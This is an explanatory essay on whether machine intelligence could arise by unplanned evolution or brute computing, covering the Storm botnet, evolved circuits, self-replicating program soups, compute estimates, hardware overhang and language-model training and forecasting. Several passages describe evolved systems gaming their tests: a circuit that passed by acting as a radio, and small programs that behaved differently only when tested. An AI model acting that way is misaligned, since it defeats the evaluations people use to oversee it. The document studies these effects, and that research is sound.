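| Holz and colleagues | 5,000 to 40,000 | Online at once on its newer network, December 2007 to February 2008 |
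| Kanich and colleagues | Probably under 40,000 | Active, early 2008 |

Much of the spread comes from how people counted. Kanich and colleagues found that counting the identifiers seen in a typical day gave over 900,000 bots, while counting Internet addresses gave over 300,000. Such counts run high because home computers change address, innocent file-sharing programs used the same network, and other people were filling it with false entries to disrupt it. Holz and colleagues saw nearly 1.8 million addresses on the older network during October 2007, so counting addresses can easily produce Hughes's figure. These measurements all came after his talk, and more machines catch an infection over time than are online at any moment, so they don't refute him. Bailey's figure is much harder to defend because it is over 600 times the highest count of machines online at once.

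Hughes's argument depends less on the size of the botnet than on who was changing it. Holz and colleagues describe human operators who kept changing their tactics. The operators ran more than 21 email campaigns, many tied to holidays or the news, and in October 2007 they changed how the bots communicated. The servers that distributed Storm repackaged it every minute to make the file look different, but this didn't change what the program did. Storm spread, and security firms removed the versions they recognised, but people supplied the useful variations. Storm is good evidence that software on a network can be hard to remove, but very weak evidence that it evolves by itself.

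Leitl had called people who write evolving worms a real danger seven years earlier. But he assumed that such a worm would need a lot of resources and take a long time to get started, because software that modifies itself must first become good at doing so.

### Circuits that researchers evolved

Leitl was more worried about laboratories, and thought de Garis was working on the technologies most likely to succeed. But de Garis had not built his billion-neuron brain by 2001. In 2000 he had left ATR for Starlab, a research company in Brussels. ATR closed his old laboratory in February 2001, and Starlab went bankrupt the same year.

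In 2002 de Garis and Michael Korkin published the last paper on the project. Their machine could evolve a circuit of about 1,000 neurons in seconds, and update 75 million neurons fast enough to control a robot. The 75 million figure, 7.5% of the original goal, is the hardware's capacity rather than the size of a working brain. De Garis won a grant of three million yuan in 2008 to build an artificial brain in China, and retired in 2010 without having produced anything like a general intelligence.

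A rough calculation suggests that one reason is the amount of human work involved. A brain of 75 million neurons would need about 75,000 of these circuits. At ten seconds each, the machine could evolve them all in about nine days. But people would have to decide what each circuit should do and write a test for it, which would take about twenty years at ten tests a day.

Leitl was glad that the Singularity Institute had ruled out evolutionary programming, but he warned that evolution might come in "via the back door" once code was rewriting code. He urged the institute to keep revising its goals and its implementation. A program that rewrites itself produces variants and keeps those that do well on some measure. That measure works as a test of fitness, even if the programmers don't call it one. The resulting program may score well without being what they meant to build.

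Two experiments at the University of Sussex show how this happens. In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson set out to evolve a circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one, on a chip whose connections software can rewire. The circuit could use only 100 of the chip's cells and had no clock to measure time. Thompson started with 50 random configurations, tried each on the real chip, and bred from those that separated the tones best. After a few thousand generations he had a circuit that did the job almost perfectly.

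Thompson found it very hard to explain how the circuit worked. Some cells had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit got worse when he fixed their values. It also performed worse when he moved it to another part of the same chip. His test had rewarded any physical effect that helped in that particular piece of silicon, including effects that engineers normally design around.

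How We Get To Next's *Superintelligence Now!* describes how Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used software to try to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular repeating signal. The software tried random connections between transistors and kept the arrangements whose output came closest to a steady rhythm. It eventually produced a good signal, but Bird and Layzell could find no oscillator in the circuit. Computers in the room were giving off faint radio waves in time with their clocks. The evolved circuit had passed the test by working as a radio, using the tracks on the circuit board as an antenna and amplifying the signal it picked up.

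In both experiments, once a circuit separated the tones or produced the rhythm, selection did not favor any further ability. How We Get To Next concludes that people will probably need evolution to build a machine that outthinks them, and that they may be unable to understand the result. Both Sussex circuits puzzled their makers, which is good evidence that people may not understand what evolution produces. But the circuits offer little support for the claim that building such a machine will probably require evolution, because a tone detector and a radio are very far from general intelligence.

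### Programs that copy themselves

Perhaps the tests were too narrow, and evolution would go further if researchers stopped scoring anything. The biologist Thomas Ray tried this around 1990 with a virtual computer named Tierra. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes how he wrote a program that could copy itself and let its mutated descendants compete for processor time and memory. The original program had 80 instructions. Soon parasites of 45 instructions appeared, which had lost the copying code and ran their neighbours' copy of it instead. Then programs evolved that resisted the parasites.

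Much of this evolution made programs smaller. Shorter programs take less time to copy, and Ray eventually saw one that could copy itself with 22 instructions. Tierra didn't reward programs for solving any problem except how to get copied. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes Tierra's dynamics as "limited but interesting".

Ray thought a richer environment might help. In the later 1990s he spread Tierra over a network of real computers and let the programs sense conditions on other machines and move to them. He hoped for something like the Cambrian explosion, the period when most major groups of animals appear in the fossil record. The programs adapted to the network, but no such explosion followed.

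Ray had also written the first self-copying program. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, most of them at Google, asked whether one could arise without anyone writing it. They filled a computer's memory with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each, in a language where only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. In each round the computer joined random pairs end to end, ran the joined code, and split it again, with no test of fitness. Because the joined code could overwrite any part of itself, a program could in principle copy itself over its partner.

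Self-copying programs took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. They took over within 128 rounds in only 3 of 1,000 runs, so the random starting material rarely contained a successful replicator. Takeovers were about as common when the researchers turned off random mutation, and they concluded that the interactions between programs were mainly responsible. One self-copying program they examined had a loop of eight instructions at one end and the same loop written backwards at the other. It copied itself in reverse, but the copy was identical because the program read the same in both directions.

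Two years later, members of the same team revised that conclusion. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) used a tool that could detect a replicator directly, so they no longer had to wait for one to take over. They compared the interacting programs with simple random sampling.

| How the programs arose | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Interaction between pairs | 5 million |
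| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 treated as an instruction | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps by making it easier for a program to start copying at exactly the right distance. With a sensible choice of bytes, replicators appeared much faster by chance alone than through interaction, though they still needed interaction to spread. The team also blocked the process by which longer pieces of code form from shorter ones that programs had already copied. Replicators still appeared but no longer took over. So this system mostly shows that short replicators are common enough for a computer to find one by chance. It doesn't show complexity building up step by step before the first replicator.

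The length of the shortest possible replicator seems to matter a great deal. In one version of the language Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write took 60 bytes, and none appeared in billions of executions. None appeared in a variant with a 25-byte replicator either. Replicators spread readily in both languages when the researchers inserted one, so the obstacle was finding one. Any program with general intelligence would surely be far longer than 60 bytes, and nobody could expect to find it without a long series of useful intermediate steps.

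*Computational Life* left open how much complexity could follow. Some runs using the instructions of a real processor, the Z80, produced several generations of replicators, each displacing the last, but the replicators were still mainly getting better at copying. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) also rewarded programs for calculating. They spread 524,288 random 32-byte Z80 programs over 32 regions and gave each region a polynomial to calculate. A program that got three sample answers right became up to three times as likely to interact, and so had more chances to copy itself.

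Programs that could both copy themselves and do the arithmetic evolved from random bytes. The first successful replicators used all 32 bytes for copying, and the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. Later ones copied themselves with only a few bytes, which left room for arithmetic. When the researchers kept the regions completely separate, the programs solved nothing harder than straight-line functions. Letting 5% of pairings cross between regions allowed solutions to easy tasks to become starting points for harder ones. Populations 32 times larger, each working on one task in isolation, solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks.

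This is probably the best evidence for evolved intelligence, since both reproduction and a useful skill arose from noise. But researchers chose the tasks and arranged the regions. Progress also levelled off, which Cicala and colleagues attribute to the 32-byte limit and to programs' inability to cooperate on a task. Programs solved more of the hard tasks in a version where the computer copied them, so having to evolve reproduction as well was a handicap if the goal was only good solvers.

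A result from Cicala and colleagues bears directly on Leitl's warning. They penalised programs for using many steps during the test, but not during interactions. One memory slot held the test input, usually a number above zero, during the test and always held zero during interactions. In a minority of runs, programs evolved to check this slot and stop early only when it wasn't zero. These programs were only 32 bytes long, yet they behaved differently when tested, which nobody had intended.

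### The cost of repeating natural evolution

None of these experiments came close to the scale of life on Earth. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated what it would cost to match that scale by simulating the nervous systems of evolving animals. They left out the earlier evolution of cells, on the grounds that engineers have electricity and don't need to reinvent metabolism. The estimate has four steps:

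1. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10⁵, they have 10²⁴ between them.
2. Other animals might raise the total to 10²⁵ neurons.
3. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old. To repeat a billion years in one, the simulation has to run a billion times faster than life, which is like running 10³⁴ neurons at normal speed.
4. Simulating one neuron for one second takes anywhere from about one arithmetical operation, in the most abstract models, to about 10¹⁰ in the most detailed.

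Shulman and Bostrom give the result as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, sustained for a year. But their own inputs give a lower end of about 10³⁴, a thousand times higher. Bostrom repeated the published range in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made another estimate in 2020 as part of a forecast of AI progress. It covers the computation done by all animals from the first neurons to modern humans (Ahuja and Schmidt 2023). Cotra assumed that the average ancestor did about as much computing as a nematode worm, and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any one time. Her total was about 10⁴¹ operations.

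Developers report AI training as a total number of operations, so the rates per second need multiplying by the 3 × 10⁷ seconds in a year to give comparable totals. The research organisation Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. It finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

| Estimate | Total operations | Multiple of the largest known run | Years to reach it at fivefold growth |
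|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, published lower end | 3 × 10³⁸ | 600 billion | 17 |
| Cotra | 10⁴¹ | 200 trillion | 20 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, lower end from their inputs | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 600 trillion | 21 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, upper end | 3 × 10⁵¹ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 35 |

The years only illustrate the size of the gap. Much of the growth has come from buying more chips, and nobody can multiply spending at that rate for decades. Some 2026 systems may have used more computing than Grok 4 without their developers publishing a figure. But even a training run a hundred times larger than Grok 4's would fall short of the lowest estimate by a factor of several billion.

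The estimate could be too low. It leaves out the animals' bodies and surroundings, which a simulation might need in some form. Earth's example may also mislead, because everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, whether that happens on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A faithful repeat of Earth's history might therefore fail to produce intelligence almost every time, and the computing power needed would include all the failed runs. Shulman and Bostrom find that how much this matters depends on unsettled questions about how to reason from one's own existence, but they think the evolutionary record rules out many specific ways in which intelligence might be extremely hard to evolve.

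The estimate could also be far too high, because natural evolution is a wasteful way to search for intelligence. It favors animals that leave more offspring, and a better brain often isn't worth the extra food or longer childhood. Much selection went into contests between parasites and immune systems. The same fatal mutations also keep occurring, however often selection removes them. A researcher could select directly for reasoning, use brief, abstract tests without simulating an animal's whole life, and step in when the search got stuck. The tests could also be arranged from easy to hard. Cicala and colleagues saw a small example of this when easy polynomials led to harder ones.

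Nobody knows how much computation all this would save. Shulman and Bostrom write that it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Saving 5 orders would leave even the lowest estimate millions of times above the largest known training run. Saving 10 would bring the lowest estimate down to about 60 times that run, which developers might reach within a few years. Saving 25 would bring even the highest estimate within the amount of computation used to train Grok 4. Companies that train large neural networks already use a far more directed search than evolution, calculating how to adjust all of a network's connections to reduce its errors.

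Most of these savings need a person trying to produce intelligence, so they would not help a program evolving unattended on the Internet. If Storm had 40,000 machines and each could spare ten billion operations a second, the botnet would have done about 10²² operations in a year, some 16 orders of magnitude below the lowest estimate. With Bailey's 50 million machines, it would still have been 13 orders of magnitude short.

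## Does more computing power reduce the understanding needed to build a mind?

Anyone with enough computing power to repeat natural evolution would need almost no idea of how minds work. Nobody around 2000 had anything like that much, but hardware was improving quickly, and several writers asked what the improvement would do for machine intelligence. They made three claims that are easy to confuse:

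- Computing power is necessary. However clever a program is, it can't do what a brain does on a computer that is far too small.
- Computing power is sufficient. Once computers are large enough, machine intelligence will follow without much delay.
- Computing power can replace understanding. The more of it researchers have, the less they need to know about how intelligence works.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought computing power was necessary and came close to thinking it sufficient. Moravec (1998) wrote in *Power and Presence* that its growth determines how quickly intelligent machines arrive. Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil also thought it necessary, but they treated the software as a separate problem. Yudkowsky argued that hardware can replace understanding. His claim is the most relevant to the fear of an unplanned mind, because it implies that people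 could build a mind without knowing what they had made.

Some AI researchers thought existing computers were powerful enough and only difficult conceptual problems remained. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec granted that this could seem plausible for reasoning, but called it "preposterous for sensing". Eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second, and programs that interpret such data have to weigh thousands or millions of hypotheses.

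### How much computing does a brain do?

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because roboticists had written programs that did a similar job. He reckoned that a human retina detects edges or motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

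He checked this estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of about a thirtieth of that speed. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, but nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible. The estimate also depended on how he scaled up from the retina. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalled an earlier estimate, based on the number of neurons, of 10¹³, which was ten times lower.

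Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used Moravec's figure as a lower estimate and calculated an upper one by counting signals. He assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second along each connection, and 5 bits per signal, which gives roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. Kurzweil made a similar count in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), but assumed 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶.

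All three then extrapolated the trend in computer speeds to estimate a date. The last column of the table shows when a supercomputer first reached each figure on the standard speed test, which counts arithmetic operations.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Forecast for the largest supercomputer | When one reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, also Bostrom's lower figure | 10¹⁴ | 2004 to 2008 | 2005 |
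| Kurzweil | 2 × 10¹⁶ | About 2010 | 2013 |
| Bostrom's upper figure | 10¹⁷ | 2015 to 2024 | 2018 |

These were very good forecasts of hardware. A supercomputer passed the lowest estimate in 2005 and the highest in 2018, but no thinking machine resulted either time, which is evidence against the claim that computing power is enough.

Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take about 10¹⁴ operations a second. The best supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of that, but he doubted that anyone would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one human when millions of people were available. He expected humanlike machines to make economic sense once a computer as powerful as a brain cost about $1,000, which he predicted would happen in the 2020s. By 2022 a $1,600 graphics card could do more than 80 trillion operations a second, close to his estimate, and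 general-purpose AI did grow rapidly in that decade. But developers used far more computing than he described. A single computer matching his estimate would need about 160,000 years to complete the largest known training run.

Kurzweil expected people to get the software largely by scanning brains and copying their organisation, and he allowed about another decade for machines to reach human level. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom expected the best supercomputer to match his upper estimate before 2019, but he thought it much harder to predict how long the software would take.

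The estimates differ in how much understanding of the brain they assume. Moravec's figure allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions a second, which he conceded was probably too few to simulate a real one. He was assuming very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Writing such programs requires knowing what each group does, and Bostrom pointed out that researchers might learn this only after they had built a whole brain. His upper estimate allows enough computing power to simulate every neuron individually, so researchers wouldn't need to know what the groups do.

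Much of the thousandfold difference between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ therefore comes from not knowing what the parts do. If computers double in speed every 12 to 18 months, as Bostrom assumed, making up the full difference with faster hardware would take ten to fifteen years.

Vinge expected self-aware machines to need hardware more powerful than the brain because programmers would have to experiment. A rough calculation supports him. If a computer only matched the brain's speed, and its program had to learn at a human pace, researchers would wait about twenty years, the time a person takes to grow up, to find out whether a design worked. On a computer a thousand times faster, they would know in about a week.

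### Trading hardware for understanding

In a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky argued that the minimum understanding needed to build AI falls as hardware improves. He thought it a mistake to ask instead for the minimum hardware that AI requires. Better hardware makes it easier to use brute force and to combine techniques that work for reasons nobody knows. His extreme case was natural selection, which involves no understanding at all.

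He saw no obvious reason why better hardware should also make an AI friendly. If it doesn't, each improvement makes it easier to build an unsafe AI. He jokingly called this Moore's Law of Mad Science, under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. His serious view was more restrained. He doubted that AI would be easy when somebody finally built it, because people would be trying extremely hard and one of them would succeed as soon as tremendous effort was enough.

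A mathematical example shows the same thing. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every program that could be generating what it observes, gives more weight to shorter ones, and picks the action with the best expected reward. The definition takes only a line or two, and on an infinitely fast computer AIXI would behave very intelligently. Hutter also described a version for finite computers, but its running time doubles with each extra bit of program length it considers. For programs of just 125 bytes, it grows by a factor of about 10³⁰¹.

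AIXI and natural selection show that unlimited or nearly unlimited computing power can replace understanding. They give little indication of how much understanding it can replace in the amounts people can afford. Extra computing power may also achieve very little if the method is wrong, as happened with Thomas Ray's evolving programs.

Better evidence was available in the 1990s, and Moravec had collected some of it. On computers doing a million instructions a second, the best vision programs were carefully written by hand. At 100 million, programs had so many settings that a learning procedure adjusted them better than "the overburdened programmers" could. Software that reads printed text changed in the same way. Around 1990, on computers doing ten million instructions a second, programmers wrote detectors for the parts of each letter. Once computers were ten times faster, programs could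 learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best of them learned everything that way.

The programmers of the later print-reading systems needed to know less about the shapes of letters, though they knew more about learning. This is a fairly clear example of computing power replacing one kind of understanding while requiring another. The example is narrow, because reading print is a single skill and people could easily check the results.

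In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2010 Singularity Institute paper, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues wrote that they suspected AI was mainly "a software problem that will require new insight" and that Moore's law would not solve it. Yudkowsky's chapter of two years earlier put much less weight on insight, but the two positions are compatible if better hardware reduces the insight needed without ever eliminating it. The 2010 paper itself lists faster hardware that makes "computation-hungry algorithms feasible", along with enormous datasets, among the advantages over earlier researchers.

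If more computing power steadily reduces the understanding needed to build a mind, a chart of computing power gives some idea of when AI will arrive. But if AI requires a new insight, the chart gives little warning, and the insight could come when computers are already far more powerful than they need to be.

### What a hardware overhang would do

That last possibility, called a hardware overhang, worried the institute. Yudkowsky and colleagues reported that most people in AI thought software was the bottleneck. Hardware would keep improving while researchers looked for the right software, so there might be a "glut" of computers to run many copies of an AI at high speed. In a post, the Foresight Institute similarly asked whether the "secret sauce" of AI would arrive when the processing power to run a human mind was already cheap and plentiful.

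Suppose a team finds the software when its own computers are 1,000 times as powerful as one copy needs to think at human speed. On the first day, it has some choices:

- It can run 1,000 copies at human speed.
- If the program divides well across many processors, it can run one copy at 1,000 times human speed. By the next morning that copy has done about 2.7 years of thinking.
- It can run 100 copies at ten times human speed, or some other mixture.

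Each choice gives the team 1,000 days of work per day. If the team's computers had been able to run only one copy when it found the software, it would have waited twenty years for the same capacity, assuming computing power doubled every two years. With the overhang, the team has that capacity on the first day. If the copies can improve their own program and halve the computing power each one needs, the team can run 2,000 copies on the second day with no new hardware.

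A thousand copies are less useful than a thousand different people, though, because they know the same things and tend to make the same mistakes. Speed also helps only with the thinking part of a job. If a person would spend a tenth of the job's time waiting for experiments, a copy that thinks 1,000 times faster would finish only about ten times faster.

The people who thought hardware mattered least to inventing AI had the most reason to fear the effects of hardware afterwards. Moravec thought computing power set the pace, so the first humanlike machine would only just fit on an affordable computer, with little capacity to spare. The institute thought AI was waiting for an insight, and the spare capacity would grow every year until that insight came.

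Learning creates another kind of overhang, because the computers used to train a program can then run many copies of it. Moravec expected manufacturers to train robots' programs on large computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside each robot, and then copy the results into all of them. AI companies now do much the same with models that read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By a standard approximation, training takes six operations per token for each adjustable number in the model, and running it takes two. So if a company spends 100 days training a model on 30 trillion tokens, the same computers could in principle process 90 trillion in the next 100 days, or about 10 million a second. That is enough to run about 200,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each. The true number would be lower because running copies usually uses the chips less efficiently.

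So far this capacity hasn't produced the sudden first day described in the worked example. Each new model has replaced a somewhat weaker one that was already running in very large numbers, and companies have bought more chips as the models became more useful. The spare hardware would matter much more if a new model were far more capable than the one before it.

### How developers train a large model

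Most of today's general-purpose AI systems are large language models, which makes their training the best available test of whether computing can replace understanding. It goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers design a neural network, a long series of simple calculations with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. They set these at random, so the network starts out knowing nothing.
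2. They feed it passages from a huge collection of text. At each point the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next.
3. They measure how badly it did. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example "I really like chocolate". The engineers give the network the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 50% gives an error of 0.69 and one of 1% gives 4.6. The average over all tokens is the loss, also known as log-perplexity.
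4. The computer calculates, for every parameter, whether raising or lowering it would reduce the loss. It changes them all slightly in the right direction and moves on to more text. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.
5. After this stage, pretraining, comes post-training. Developers train the model on examples of good answers. They also set it problems that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding, and adjust the parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

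In this procedure, the model learns to add, translate or find bugs because these abilities lower the loss or earn a reward, without anyone writing down how to do them. If a document contains the sum "347 + 268 =", a network that can add will predict the next token better than one that can't. Training therefore favours changes that help the network add, though the engineers may never find out how it does the sum.

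Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the techniques used in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. From afar, he writes, modern AI can look like ordinary software, with different techniques for different abilities. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he describes AI as "grown more than designed".

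Developers still influence the model that training produces. They choose the training text, including how much of it is computer code, and which problems the model is rewarded for solving. Pachocki thinks OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research by concentrating on it, but has given priority to automating AI research. Developers therefore have more control over the result than there is in Yudkowsky's limiting case, natural selection, even if they don't know what goes on inside the model.

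This method also uses far less computing than natural selection did. A human brain performs about 6 × 10²² operations in its first twenty years by Moravec's estimate, or 6 × 10²⁵ by Bostrom's upper estimate. The largest known training run therefore used as much computing as 8 to 8,000 brains do in that time. The comparison is loose because a brain's operations differ from a chip's. Even so, developers appear to have needed only a tiny fraction of evolution's computing to make up for much of what they don't know about how minds work.

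### Could developers foresee what a model would learn?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected examples of abilities that seemed to appear abruptly. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until training reached about 2 × 10²² operations, when performance jumped. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance, but Google's PaLM beat chance after about 2.5 × 10²⁴ training operations.

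These results fit the early worry well, because a team could build a larger version of a harmless system, change nothing else, and find that it had a new skill.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the way researchers kept score. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model gets each digit right independently, with the same probability. The score then depends heavily on whether the marker gives credit for single digits:

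| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

A model whose accuracy on each digit improves steadily from 50% to 80% scores very poorly for most of that time if only perfect answers count. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic results with partial credit, the jumps mostly became smooth improvement. They also found that more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They could also make image-recognition networks show "emergent" abilities by choosing a suitable scoring rule.

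This is a strong reply to the claim that something abrupt happens inside the model, but it is less reassuring about the consequences, because many real tasks are all-or-nothing. A program with one wrong line may not run, and an almost correct password doesn't work. A developer who measured only complete successes would still be surprised, and giving partial credit would help only if the developer had thought of the right task in advance.

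Since then researchers have become better at some kinds of forecast. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing. It also predicted GPT-4's success rate on some programming problems. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task the models couldn't yet do. The results let the researchers predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computing would gain the ability.

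Fourfold growth takes less than a year at recent rates, so that method gives only a short warning. Forecasts for particular tasks also often fail. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found in a review of published data that performance followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Small changes in the experimental setup could alter the trend completely. In general, developers can forecast how well a model will predict text much better than they can forecast what it will be able to do.

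### The loss figures of November 2026

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published its models' losses for the first time. Each model had to predict code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of the training data. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that the losses fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, in 2022, to under 0.8 for the newest models. Converted back from logarithms, the typical probability for the correct next token rose from about 37% to more than 45%. During this seemingly modest improvement, the models went from fluent conversation to expert-level cybersecurity and results on open problems in mathematics.

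Nobody could have predicted those skills from the loss. Yudkowsky, responding to the chart, wrote that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss despite coming nearly three years apart. GPT-5.2 could do far more, and Mowshowitz attributed almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period to post-training and step-by-step reasoning before answering. So even a perfect forecast of loss would not have predicted most of what changed between 2023 and late 2025.

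The loss has since begun to fall much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to data from 13 models, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break. In the nine months after it, the loss fell at a rate of about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

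This matters to the argument about hardware and understanding because steady growth in computing alone should make the yearly falls in loss smaller. Under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in computing removes about the same fraction of the avoidable loss, which leaves less for the next increase to remove. A sevenfold acceleration suggests that OpenAI suddenly used much more computing for pretraining, found better methods or data, or did both.

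The chart can't separate these explanations because it plots loss against dates. Raschka would like to see the same figures plotted against the computing power used in training. If the new models had lower losses for the same computing power, the improvement came from ideas. One METR employee, speaking personally in a comment that thezvi quotes, thinks efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration.

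Some of the acceleration may also come from how it was measured. OpenAI acknowledges that it had only a small amount of held-out code. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact, although thezvi doubts it. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can alter the loss without making a model better or worse. But that change came in 2024, so it can't easily explain a break in 2026.

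Even if new ideas caused the acceleration, computing power may have led researchers to them. Pachocki regards new algorithms largely as discoveries that researchers make as they scale up, and says that meaningful progress on algorithms tends to go with access to computing power. He describes deep learning as mostly an experimental science, in which large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise researchers. This is close to the trial and error that Vinge expected in 1993.

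### How far this matches the early worry

Pachocki recalls a night in mid-2023 when he and a colleague saw the first results that made them confident they could scale up the training of reasoning models. They stayed at the office, thinking less about the benchmark scores than about the "sobering fact" that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves in their lifetime. This is the nearest real counterpart to Vinge's scene of startled researchers, although Pachocki's team had been working towards the result. By about 2017, OpenAI had concluded that more computing power brought steady improvement, and it then sought far more than it had originally planned.

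Developers have built systems with very broad abilities without a theory of intelligence, and often without knowing which abilities the next system would have. People who worried about this in the early 2000s were right that it could happen, but mostly wrong that it might happen by accident. Thousands of people were looking for these abilities, with billions of dollars and tests designed to detect them. The timing and the particular skills still surprised them, and such surprises can be dangerous if a skill such as breaking into computers arrives before anyone has prepared for it.

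The institute's 2010 statement was also half right. The field did need new insights, such as the transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that most language models still use. But these insights were about training large networks efficiently, and people who expected a theory of thought to come first would not have recognised them as what was missing. Yudkowsky's 2008 argument fits what happened better, because hardware greatly reduced the need to understand cognition while the need for engineering skill remained high.

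His joke about IQ is less accurate for the most advanced models, which still take a large organisation and some of the most sought-after engineers in the world to build. It is closer to the truth for older models. OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared misuse. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a model of the same size and similar ability in 24 hours on one rented machine, for $672. Part of that saving came from faster chips, and the rest from better software and five years of published work that Karpathy could follow.

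## The argument for building a safe system first

As computers improve, a team needs less understanding to build a capable AI, so more teams are in a position to build one carelessly. Several people in the early circle concluded that a careful team should get there first. None of them numbered the steps, but their reasoning went roughly like this:

1. Somebody or something will produce general machine intelligence sooner or later.
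2. If nobody intervenes, it may come from a blind process, or from a team that doesn't understand what it has built.
3. Such a system would probably be dangerous.
4. Before that happens, a careful team can build a system that it understands and that is benevolent.
5. The first benevolent system could prevent later dangerous ones, or at least outweigh them.

All five claims have to be true for the plan to work. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the plan would have about a 33% chance of working. With the survival of humanity at stake, that chance might be worth taking, but only if trying does no harm when one of the claims is false.

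### The race against nanotechnology

The first detailed plan, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), was mainly a race to build a seed AI before anyone developed molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that assemble things atom by atom, including weapons and copies of themselves. Yudkowsky called nanotechnology "the primary deadline". He expected powerful organisations to rush into military uses and try to keep everyone else out, and thought the result would be nuclear war, nanotechnological war or something worse. He projected that these weapons would destroy the world if nobody intervened.

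To find the deadline, he estimated when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the others came first. He put nanotechnology at about 2010, AI at 2020, and the copying of human minds into computers at 2040, which meant AI would arrive ten years after nanotechnology. But he thought investment could speed up AI research fairly easily, so he aimed to finish between 2005 and 2010. He announced the plan on 1 January 2000 in a message headed *SITE*, which gave the target as 2010, "assuming we get started soon".

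He originally wanted a whole industry to do the work, because he thought a true mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding. Volunteers would develop the core of the AI as open-source software, which anyone can read and change. Companies would adopt it as a programming aid, first for finding bugs, and contribute their improvements to the project.

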